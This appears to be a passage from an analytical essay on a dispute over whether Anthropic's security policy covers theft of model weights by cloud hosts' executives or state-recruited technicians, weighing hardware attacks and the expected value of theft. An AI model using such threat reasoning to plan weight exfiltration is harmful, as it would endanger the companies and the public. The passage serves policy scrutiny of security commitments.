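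Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, called Habryka's scenario out of scope for the same reason. He cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition of insider threats, which seemed to him to support counting more than just employees as insiders. He was mainly worried about terrorists, and thought theft by a host's executives would add little to that risk at current capability levels. He also doubted that the three companies had teams for stealing from partners.

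Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and a reader would be unlikely to guess that it covered a competitor's management. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", which, taken literally, includes many of a host's engineers. But Karnofsky said he understood this to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why Anthropic had worded it differently. He then said that he counted a host's employees who had physical access but no authorisation as in scope, and that his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. This is hard to reconcile with his first reply unless the executives in Habryka's scenario have authorised access, which Habryka thought unlikely.

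The technical disagreement is harder to settle. Another participant pointed out that physical access to a server does not by itself give access to its data. AWS designed its Nitro system so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. This is a good answer to the idea that an executive could walk in and take the weights, but a weaker answer to the threat of a team with modified hardware and weeks to work, especially after the memory attacks published that autumn. Anthropic could settle more of the disagreement by describing what its hosts can do, but that would also help thieves.

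Habryka guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that theft would be a felony and that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, theft makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain would then be 3 per cent of the company's value, so theft would pay only if getting caught cost less than 30 per cent of that value.

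That makes the idea less absurd than Hodak suggested, but the result depends on assuming a low chance of discovery. If the chance were 30 per cent, which seems plausible for a plot involving several teams, theft would be profitable only if discovery cost the company less than a tenth of its value. Executives would also have to weigh the risk of prison. Large companies do sometimes take such risks, though. Volkswagen, which Habryka offers as a comparison, cheated on emissions tests despite similar dangers. No attempt has come to light since, but that is to be expected with a forecast of only 6 per cent.

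A foreign intelligence service could recruit a technician at one of the hosts, who would have the same access but would not be deterred by the risk to the host's share price. The public record contains more about this threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded it on either side's reading, because the policy left out both state-compromised insiders and state programmes aimed at the company. In August 2026 rud.is found that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope.
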